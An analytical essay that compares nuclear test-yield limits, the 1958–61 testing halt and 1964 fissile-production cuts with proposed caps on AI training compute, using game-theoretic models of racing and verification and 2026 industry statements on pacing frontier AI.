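The usual reply is that working around a cap takes time and money, and the delay may be the cap's purpose. Representatives of the American weapons laboratories told the Senate in 1963 that having to test underground would limit their work. They had an interest in saying so, but they would have had little to complain about if underground tests were a perfect substitute. Ifft makes the same reply about yield, calling the 150-kiloton limit "a real constraint" because the United States and the Soviet Union had both conducted many larger tests before 1976.

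An AI developer that works around a cap on training compute may end up with a product that costs more to run. The developer pays for training once, but pays for any extra computing every time the model answers. If it makes up for a smaller training run by having the model sample many answers to each question, it may match a larger model on a few important problems but find the method too expensive to offer to millions of customers. Such a cap would restrain widespread use more than it would restrain a small group with one dangerous task.

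An observer can tell whether a cap displaced the work fully or only partially by comparing the outcome with the party's earlier plans. If displacement was full, the party reaches the same weapon design or AI capability on the original date and at about the original cost. If it was partial, the result comes later, costs more or falls short. Observers need to watch for longer after a pause, because faster progress could mean that the party will make up all of the lost time or only some of it. Only a return to the old trend line would show that it had made up all of it.

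Other evidence can show where the work went. A jump in the number of exempt tests would suggest relabelling, and a move of engineers and chip orders to a rival would suggest that the work had moved there. It is harder to show that a cap pushed work into better methods, because efficiency was already improving before the cap. The sign would be faster improvement at the capped developer than at similar uncapped developers, but measuring that requires training records, which stay private under an unverified cap.

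## The case that a cap handicaps whoever keeps it

A cap that nobody can work around may still do harm if only one party keeps it. That party gives something up, while a rival that ignores the limit, or breaks it in secret, gains an advantage. People who hold this view point to the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran in secret after the United States had renounced its own, and to alleged Soviet tests above 150 kilotons. Their argument applies even if some rivals are honest, because without inspection a government may be unable to tell which ones are, and a cautious government will plan for cheating.

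### A game between two developers

In its simplest form, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between keeping a cap and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B keeps the cap | B races |
|---|---|---|
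| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B keeps the cap (5 instead of 3) or races too (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by keeping the cap. A developer that caps itself alone gets 0, the worst payoff in the table, and its rival gets 5, the best.

Repetition can change this. Suppose A keeps the cap until it catches B cheating, and races ever after. By cheating, B gains 2 in the current round, but if A notices, B loses 2 in every later round. Let q be the chance that A notices, and δ the weight that B gives to each round relative to the one before. Cheating does not pay if:

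q ≥ (1 − δ) ÷ δ

If δ is 0.9, A needs to notice only one violation in nine. If δ is 0.6, A must notice two in three, and below 0.5 even perfect monitoring is not enough. Schelling's tacit bargain can therefore hold only between rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time. The superpowers had reason to expect that, but AI developers who think one of them will win decisively within a year or two have much less to lose by cheating.

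The payoffs also change if the developers fear the technology itself. Suppose that racing creates a danger that costs both of them 3, whoever causes it. The result then depends on whether a second racer makes things worse. These are A's payoffs:

| Outcome | No fear | One racer brings the whole danger | Each racer adds the same danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 5 | 2 | 2 |
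| Only B races | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 | −2 | −5 |

If one racer is enough to create the full danger, A prefers to keep the cap if B does and to race if B races, so reassuring each developer about the other matters more than threatening it. If each racer adds to the danger, A does better by keeping the cap even if B races, because −3 is better than −5. A lone cap can therefore make sense for a developer who believes its own work would add to the risk of catastrophe, but it makes little sense for one who thinks the rival will cause the catastrophe anyway.

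Some sceptics doubt that rivals share enough aims for such reassurance to work. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to keep stable. But a government can want to overturn that order and still fear nuclear war or AI it cannot control.

### Why rivals do not simply admit inspectors

If secrecy is the problem, rivals could open their sites to each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they seldom do. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it and offers concessions in return for restraint. Leaving out discounting, a deal without inspection can hold if:

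(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet produced it. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses if caught. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state must detect it at least a third of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection rate rises to seven in eight. An uninspected limit is therefore much harder to sustain when a skilled rival can develop the technology quickly.

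Violations are harder to detect when a technology is dual-use, because forbidden work resembles permitted work. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and distinctive, with cyber weapons, which are neither. They also point out that if a state already knows how to build nuclear weapons, a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when a hundred are allowed. By that reasoning, a ceiling has an advantage over a moratorium, even though a breach of a moratorium is easier to recognise.

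Inspection makes violations easier to detect, but it can also reveal where a country's forces are weak or how to attack them. A deal needs enough openness to reassure the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

A government that stops a weapons programme without verification can give up the weapons and still be treated as if it were building them, as Iraq was. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies continued to presume that the programmes existed, and the United States invaded in 2003. The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had hidden weapons work before and planned to resume it once sanctions ended.

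Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the years between the world wars. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful limits covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself. This record suggests that limits are more promising for things outsiders can see, such as large nuclear tests, than for things they cannot.

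Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, apply this reasoning to technology with civilian uses. Every modern arms control agreement limits something that civilians can also use, so civilian uses do not rule out a deal. The prospects for a deal depend on how alike the military and civilian versions look, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look closely to tell similar versions apart, and when the technology is widespread, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. Limits are therefore hardest to agree on when the versions look alike and the technology is widespread.

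AI comes close to that worst case. The same model can answer customers' questions or help plan a cyberattack, and an inspector with enough access to count a developer's operations might also learn its methods. Companies can reduce the problem by admitting an independent evaluator instead of a rival. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Two hostile governments would find it harder to agree on an evaluator they both trust.

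### How much a lead can buy

So far the two developers have been evenly matched, but in practice one is often ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

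The payoff is 1 for winning safely, nothing after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping to about s − Δ. That gives the second team a payoff of s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It therefore holds back as long as:

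s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, it can maintain only 0.2. More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. So can better information about capabilities, partly because teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to reduce safety. An inspection that reveals how capable each developer's models are could therefore do harm that an inspection of safety measures alone would not.

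Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He said that only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

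If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up half of a lead over another American developer. It uses up a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese developer, or an eighth of a 12-month lead. Amodei's figures are closer to upper limits than averages, so the usual share may be larger. A developer that is behind has no lead to lose and falls further back.

The calculation probably overstates the loss by treating six weeks without pretraining as six weeks of lost progress. Anthropic's smaller research projects will make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But WPXI reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

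### Who makes this argument about AI

Many people who say that no developer can slow down alone would like the whole industry to slow down. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to control, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause.

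The statement had 1,224 signatures soon after publication, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. One early tally, which Mowshowitz reproduced, found that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with one another.

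Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in a classic prisoner's dilemma. The signatories' reasoning is often closer to the version of the game in which one racer endangers everyone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People with that fear want to stop if others do, so they have more to gain from coordination than players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

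In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI similarly wrote that coordinated pacing is likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Others use the same rivalry to argue against slowing down at all. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reported that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump. Trump and Leavy treat a slowdown as a loss to China, whereas the employees asked in their statement for a way to avoid that loss.

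Companies also have an interest in saying that they cannot act alone, since it excuses them for continuing. Coordination could also benefit them commercially. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful American companies would set the industry's limits under an antitrust waiver. The claim that nobody slows alone is too strong if taken literally, because OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in 2026.

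### Spending part of a lead

A leader can slow down without falling behind if it gives up only part of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It compares them to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. It concludes that limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

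Delaying releases might handicap the United States even less. If learning from American models gives Chinese developers six months of progress, and American companies release each new model six months later, Chinese developers have six months' less progress to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best models might then hardly change. This depends on the unreleased models staying secret, since Chinese developers could learn from a stolen model without waiting for its release.

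In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's. If American developers stopped using half of theirs, they would still have about four and a half times as much as China. Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI improves, because it can be used to run AI researchers as well as experiments. The advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or count for less if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate.

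These estimates support a cap on all American developers much better than a cap on one. A company that limits only itself has no ninefold advantage over its American competitors, and export controls do not restrict those competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Another six weeks of delay would use up all of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only a quarter to a half of a lead over Chinese developers.

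## What a limit on nuclear test yields blocked

A ceiling on test yields can restrain weapons work only where designers need large explosions. By the early 1970s, they were testing to try out new designs, to confirm that old weapons still worked, and to expose missiles and communications equipment to a blast so that engineers could harden them. In March 1974, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two of Henry Kissinger's advisers, concluded in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* that even a ceiling of a few kilotons would allow enough testing to keep existing weapons reliable and to study blast effects. It would hamper the improvement of weapons more powerful than the ceiling, but designers could still test some of those improvements at reduced yield.

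Testing at reduced yield works because the most powerful weapons explode in two stages, with a smaller nuclear explosion setting off a much larger one. Designers can learn much from an explosion that releases only part of the energy, and estimate the rest from earlier full-size tests. The method therefore works better for countries that have already tested similar weapons.

In March 1958 a National Security Council working group chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe estimated that a light thermonuclear warhead (one that gets much of its energy from fusion) would probably need a test at about a quarter of its full yield, and that an eighth might be enough for some other designs. By those estimates, a test at 150 kilotons could support a warhead of 600 or even 1,200 kilotons, which suggests why a high limit on test yields could still allow very large weapons.

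### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt compared three possible ceilings on nuclear tests. Each limited the strength of a test's seismic signal, so the permitted yield depended on the rock around the explosion.

| Ceiling | Seismic magnitude | Yield it would allow | Effect on new nuclear states that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.75 | About 140 kilotons in hard rock | Slight |
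| Medium | 4.5 | 5 kilotons in hard rock, 50 in soft | Slight |
| Low | 4.0 | 2 to 20 kilotons | Severe |

They warned that the high ceiling would be "an international laughing matter" unless both governments firmly committed to lowering it. They also called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement", but thought it was the safest choice if Kissinger needed some initiative on testing. Just over three months later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty with a limit slightly above the high ceiling and no schedule for lowering it.

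Participants disagree about how the two leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side replied, Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, so Kissinger raised the American offer.

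Ernest Graves, an army general who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, remembered that the proposed limit started at 50 kilotons and credited the weapons establishment with raising it to 150. The laboratories had told him that a low limit would hold back better designs. If designers could halve a warhead's weight without reducing its yield, the missile carrying it could be smaller and cheaper, so restricting warhead tests might raise the cost of the whole weapon.

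The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, repeats what Kissinger's former deputy William Hyland said at an embassy reception in 1984. The American military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons, Kissinger thought that too high and settled on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and Nixon then held out for 150. The Soviet weapons ministry and military had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four at 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields.

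The 1974 documents better fit an account in which the Americans raised their proposed threshold. In June, Kissinger told the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974) that the threshold must be at least 100 kilotons. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) proposed a magnitude of 5.8, which is roughly 160 kilotons in hard rock on Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's scale. It also required that the treaty leave room to modernize American nuclear forces. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit records 150 kilotons as the American proposal.

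Seismic stations abroad could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so verification did not require a limit as high as 150. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The Nevada site was too close to Las Vegas for very large tests, and testing at the alternative site, the Alaskan island of Amchitka, raised political and environmental objections. The Soviet Union could keep using the remote Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American analysts thought it had conducted underground tests of up to about three megatons. For the United States, the treaty therefore mostly ruled out tests that were already hard to carry out at home.

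### The rush before March 1976

The same June memorandum said that the treaty's ban should not start before January 1, 1976, and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to draw up a programme that would "complete all essential testing above a 100 KT threshold" by then. The programme was due to Nixon by June 19, two weeks before he signed the treaty. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected Britain, which tested in Nevada, to want a similar delay to finish work on a new warhead.

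Graves recalled insisting on 18 months and winning extra money for high-yield tests. The weapons establishment struggled to finish the programme in time, but he considered it a success overall. The limit took effect on March 31, 1976 (Norris and Cochran, 1994, *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*), so the two countries had almost 21 months from the signing. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay to the negotiations on the companion treaty on peaceful explosions, which took just as long. But Kissinger's order shows that, before those negotiations began, the White House already wanted the time for testing.

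During those months the United States tested prototypes of its next strategic warheads and bombs at yields from 300 kilotons to about a megaton, or about two to seven times the coming limit. Roger Batzel, then director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1987 that these tests had provided enough data to certify the yields of the MX and Trident II missile warheads and the B83 bomb. American analysts usually assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

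Those three weapons entered service between 1983 and 1990. The rush to test before the limit began gave American designers the high-yield data for major strategic weapons fielded during the 14 years when nobody inspected compliance. A government that caps only its own tests can also rush them beforehand, because it chooses when the cap starts.

### What was left for the limit to block

Between the limit's effective date and ratification in 1990, the United States conducted about 220 underground nuclear explosions (about 15 a year) and the Soviet Union about 278 (about 19 a year), according to van der Vink and Paine. Norris and Cochran found that the United States had averaged 43 tests a year in the 1960s, but a limit on the size of explosions does not by itself explain a fall in their number.

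Earlier testing rates give a rough estimate of how many large tests the limit prevented. According to Timerbaev, the United States conducted seven tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and the Soviet Union conducted 18. At that pace, the United States would have conducted about 20 more before ratification and the Soviet Union about 50. These figures are probably too high because, Timerbaev writes, both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s.

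The limit also came too late to achieve American planners' main aim, which was to stop the Soviet Union from developing warheads that could destroy missile silos but were small enough to fit several on one missile. By March 1974, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought Soviet designers had probably already tested one small enough. They thought it might not be ideal, but that more warheads and better accuracy would make up for its faults.

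Missiles kept getting more accurate after 1976, so they could destroy a target with a smaller explosion. Designers also got better at estimating a warhead's full yield from a smaller test. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the limit's effect on the arms race was marginal from the start and that both changes reduced it further.

Robert Barker, the Defense Department official who led the American negotiators on test limits, disagreed in Senate testimony in 1987. By then most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so Barker thought that even an occasional illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons would have military value. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have given up something useful by keeping to the limit. But Barker was arguing for stricter verification, and by the working group's fraction of a quarter, a 500-kiloton warhead would need a test of only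 125 kilotons, which the limit allowed.

The most likely effect of the limit was some loss of certainty about new, large warheads. Neither Graves nor van der Vink and Paine name a weapon that either country cancelled or postponed because of the limit.

### The halt of 1958 to 1961

A complete halt to testing blocked much more. Bethe's working group tried to forecast the effects some months before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing. It expected American designers to have tested warheads in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of 1958. The heavy ones were already close to the best achievable performance, so further tests of them would add little.

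The expected losses were in lighter weapons. Without more tests, the United States would not get much better thermonuclear warheads for submarine-launched missiles or for shooting down incoming missiles. It would also lack cheap, small battlefield weapons and low-yield "clean" weapons that produce less fallout, and it would know too little about explosions at great altitude and deep underground.

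The Soviet Union was behind in nearly every weight class of warhead, so it had more to gain from further tests. But the working group thought the Soviets would probably have warheads for most of their major military needs before the halt began. Each country could also make up for an imperfect warhead with a better missile. The group's members could not agree whether a halt would leave the United States better or worse off militarily.

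They also predicted that the laboratories' scientists would keep working and build up a stock of untested ideas if they expected tests to resume, but that the weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly if the scientists thought the halt was permanent.

In the first year or so of the moratorium, Edward Teller, then director of Livermore, reported to the Atomic Energy Commission that a longer one would "very markedly" reduce the rate of progress, even if the laboratory put more effort into substitutes for tests. Livermore had already cut its testing staff from about 350 to about 150. Teller was a leading opponent of test bans and had reason to stress the damage. But he also hoped that, in some areas at least, Livermore could develop one or perhaps two generations of weapons without a single test, by doing more elaborate calculations and using nuclear material less sparingly. In February 1960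 he was still planning for both a resumption of testing and a longer moratorium, roughly the outlook that the working group thought would keep a laboratory productive.

Some nuclear experiments continued during the halt. After it began, designers discovered that certain weapons already in production might not be safe in an accident, because their conventional explosive could go off at a single point and start a nuclear reaction. To study this, Los Alamos conducted 35 very small experiments and Livermore 11, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The laboratories limited the nuclear energy released to the equivalent of about a pound of high explosive, and the largest experiment released less than a hundredth of a pound. President Eisenhower ruled that these were not nuclear weapon tests.

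The Soviet Union made a similar distinction. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, listed 85 such experiments at the Kazakhstan test site between 1958 and 1989 and left them out of the catalogue of Soviet tests. The National Research Council found that Soviet designers had made them a much more regular part of weapons development, whereas the Americans used them only to check safety. Each government thus decided for itself which experiments were too small to count as tests. The experiments were far too small to replace the tests that the halt prevented, though before testing resumed in 1961, American officials considered using similar ones to develop weapons.

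The delay continued after the halt ended. A working group of the Carter administration's Special Coordination Committee later wrote that the United States responded to the Soviet resumption within a few weeks by testing an existing weapon. But the group said the American programme had declined so far that it needed well over a year to conduct a significant test of a new design. The group must have been using a strict definition of "significant", since Norris and Cochran count 98 American tests in 1962, the most in any year. They attribute this to the expected ban on atmospheric testing, so it was another rush to test before a deadline.

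The halt of nearly three years is stronger evidence of restraint than the 150-kiloton limit, because it delayed work that designers wanted to do and could not do well by other means. It is less certain how much of that delay remained after the surge of testing in 1961 and 1962. A shorter halt can be hard to see in test totals that cover several years. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985, yet it conducted 61 underground explosions between 1984 and 1987, compared with 62 by the United States.

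### What each range of yields makes possible

Two expert reports, written a decade apart, set out what a country could achieve with tests of different sizes. Both the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) and the National Research Council's report of 2012 were mainly concerned with secret tests under a complete ban, but their tables also show what a ceiling at each level would leave possible. They distinguish countries with long experience of testing from newcomers. They also mention boosted weapons, which use a small amount of fusion fuel to get more energy from a fission explosion. In simplified form, the 2012 table comes to this:

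| Largest test | A new nuclear state could | An experienced state could also |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear yield | Develop simple, bulky and inefficient fission weapons | Gain limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Up to 100 tons | Gain experience, test for safety and work on simple designs | Develop some weapons well below a kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Work on better fission weapons | Prove compact weapons of up to a kiloton |
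| 1 to 10 kilotons | Begin on boosted weapons, and eventually develop small thermonuclear ones | Fully develop small boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually develop full-size thermonuclear weapons | Develop new kinds of thermonuclear weapon |

The 2002 table has a top boundary of 20 kilotons instead of 10 but is otherwise much the same. The 2012 committee warned that any such table risks oversimplifying.

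Even a complete test ban would not stop a country from building its first crude weapon. The United States dropped a type of bomb on Hiroshima that it had never tested, and South Africa built six weapons without a nuclear test. Once a newcomer has enough nuclear material, tests matter most for moving beyond a crude weapon to one that is light enough for a missile or gets more energy from the same material. The 2002 report predicted that if every country observed a complete ban, boosted and thermonuclear weapons would not spread to new countries unless a country that had them passed on a weapon or a detailed design.

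All the thresholds in the table lie far below 150 kilotons. A ceiling of one kiloton would have blocked most of the later achievements, and a ceiling of ten would have blocked some, but ceilings of 75, 100 and 150 kilotons all permit every kind of weapon listed. The negotiators' choice among those three numbers therefore made little difference to which kinds of weapon a country could develop. The 1974 dispute mattered to the laboratories because they wanted to measure particular large warheads at or near full yield.

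### Weapons work without test explosions

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all observed a halt in testing since China's last test in 1996. The treaty banning all tests has never entered into force, so each country decides for itself whether to continue the halt. This halt is the best evidence of what weapon designers can do without nuclear explosions, because it has lasted much longer than earlier ones and the laboratories have had money to develop substitutes for testing.

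In the United States, the Stockpile Stewardship Program combines computer simulation with the records of more than 1,000 past tests. Scientists also conduct subcritical experiments, using conventional explosives to shock small samples of plutonium or uranium without starting a chain reaction. These experiments show how the material behaves under extreme pressure. X-ray machines image weapon components as they implode. The French programme includes a large laser for studying fusion.

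Computers became much faster over the period in which they had to replace nuclear tests. American designers created much of the current stockpile using computers from the 1970s and early 1980s that performed about ten million operations a second. By 2000 an ordinary personal computer was a hundred times faster, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

These methods have almost completely replaced nuclear tests for maintaining existing weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reported that the 2002 panel, which included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, found that the United States could keep its stockpile safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. Ten years later, the National Research Council found that all five countries had maintained their arsenals and that Russia and China had modernized theirs.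 The heads of the American laboratories told the committee that even if they were allowed to conduct very small nuclear experiments again, they would rather spend the money on modelling and non-nuclear work.

Simulations are less trustworthy for new designs than for weapons that resemble ones already tested. The 2012 report concluded that countries could rely only on designs similar to those already tested, and that Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their experience without several tests of more than a kiloton each.

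France prepared for this problem before it stopped testing. Its government could not guarantee that factories would be able to make identical copies of ageing warheads, and it would not be able to test replacements. French designers therefore used their final series of tests, which began in 1995, to validate a "robust" warhead concept, and they based the later replacements on it. As in 1974, a government that knew a limit was coming carried out its essential tests beforehand.

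The weapons that the halt prevented are harder to identify. While it was still testing, the United States studied several advanced types that would have needed several tests of more than a kiloton to become usable weapons. None had entered service by 2012, but the National Research Council says this was mainly because the military never established a need for them, so the halt was only part of the reason.

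In Russia, the clearest effect may have been on costs. According to the 2002 report, Russia remanufactured its warheads every ten years, though its designers would probably have preferred longer-lasting ones. Redesigning them would likely have required tests above 10 kilotons. Some members of the Russian weapons establishment also wanted thousands of new battlefield weapons with yields of only 10 to 100 tons. The 2002 panel doubted that Russia could develop a new weapon of that kind with confidence under a complete test ban. The 2012 committee thought Russia could almost certainly field low-yield weapons based on past designs.

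The halt has restricted countries more if they had run fewer tests. According to the 2002 report, China had conducted 45 tests when it stopped, and the Soviet Union had conducted 715. More tests might have given China smaller and lighter warheads, which would make it easier to put several on one missile, but the panel noted that China could already do that with warheads it had tested. By 2012 China had also moved from missiles at fixed sites toward mobile ones, which are harder to destroy. Bethe's working group had predicted in 1958 that countries unable to improve their warheads would improve their missiles instead.

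## Limits on fissile production, missile range and laboratory cultures

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a limit on producing these materials should be harder to work around than a limit on the size of tests. But a country with a large stock can keep building weapons long after it cuts production. Limits on missile flights, missile range and laboratory cultures may have the same weakness, because a cap slows a party only if it still needs more of what the cap restricts.

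### The production cuts of 1964

On April 20, 1964, President Johnson announced that the United States would reduce its production of enriched uranium over the next four years. Together with earlier cuts, this would lower plutonium production by 20% and enriched uranium production by 40%, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported that it was closing four of its 14 plutonium reactors and would cut the power used by its three enrichment plants from 5,250 megawatts to 2,970 by 1968. The 40% reduction was relative to the production the commission had previously planned, not to what the plants were making at the time.

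The Soviet Union made an announcement the same day, but its promise was vaguer. Khrushchev told Johnson privately, in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, that his government would stop building two large new plutonium reactors. He gave no figure for enriched uranium, because he wanted to take account of everything the NATO countries produced and knew nothing of France's plans. He called the step useful but "not a disarmament measure".

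Hansard (1964) records Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home telling Parliament that Britain was already gradually ending its production of military plutonium and had reduced its supplies to the minimum its forces needed. Britain did not promise a new cut. When a member asked about the lack of policing, Douglas-Home replied that the arrangement suited everybody, "so nobody will be tempted to break it".

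American production fell further than Johnson had promised. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and shut nine of its 14 production reactors during the 1960s, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010). Plutonium production took longer to fall. At Hanford, the larger of the two American sites, it peaked at 5.3 tons in 1965, even as three of the site's older reactors were closing. A newly completed reactor at Hanford probably made up for some of the loss.

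Surplus stocks explain most of the American cut. Before Johnson's first announcement in January 1964, the commission and the Defense Department had studied their long-range needs and found that production at full capacity was no longer necessary. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, recommended the further uranium cut on February 13, more than three weeks before Johnson proposed a joint announcement to Khrushchev. The commission had also announced a smaller cut in enrichment in 1961 and begun postponing uranium purchases in 1962.

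The U.S. State Department's earlier *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff of the Production of Fissionable Materials* suggests how large the surplus was. It concluded that the United States could maintain a very substantial retaliatory force with only 25% to 50% of its 1963 stockpile. At the peak of production, American plants had been making enough highly enriched uranium for more than 4,000 warheads a year.

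The cut was also reversible. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* from January 1964, Seaborg pointed out that the government might want to restart the closed reactors, and the officials present agreed that the president's statement allowed it. In 1983 the Reagan administration, which planned a larger stockpile, switched one Hanford reactor back to making weapon-grade plutonium. The reactor had been producing electricity and a lower grade of plutonium.

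The cut did not slow work on new weapons either. The United States announced 29 underground weapons tests in 1964. A few years later, *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (Seaborg) to President Johnson* described further tests as absolutely necessary for new missiles and missile defences. Seaborg also advised Johnson not to call for a complete halt to producing fissile material for weapons without more study, even though the country had by then closed seven reactors and cut production of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, by two-thirds. Its largest plant for highly enriched uranium had switched mainly to making reactor fuel, including about six tons a year of very highly enriched uranium for naval reactors.

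### What the Soviet promise prevented

The Soviet Union kept producing plutonium for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that Soviet reactors made about 4.5 tons a year from 1965 to 1990. At the panel's figure of four kilograms per weapon, each year's output would be enough for about 1,100 weapons.

Khrushchev had promised only to stop building two reactors, so continued production did not break his word. Nuclear Engineering International lists two new plutonium reactors that started up at Seversk in Siberia in 1964 and 1965, so at least one began operating after the announcement. These may not have been the two reactors he promised to stop building.

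Khrushchev's promise to cancel two reactors may still have limited how much plutonium the Soviet Union could make. Graphite reactors made almost all of the country's plutonium, and Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, dates none of them later than 1965. The newest each produced about half a ton of weapon-grade plutonium a year, so two more would have added about a ton, or 22% of annual production. This is an upper estimate of the promise's effect, because Khrushchev may have been cancelling reactors he no longer wanted.

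The record for uranium is less favourable. Podvig estimates that the enrichment plant in the Urals had a capacity of about 1.8 million separative work units a year in 1962 and about 6.2 million in 1971. These units measure the effort needed to concentrate uranium-235. Most of the growth came from centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Some centrifuges went into new buildings, and others replaced old equipment.

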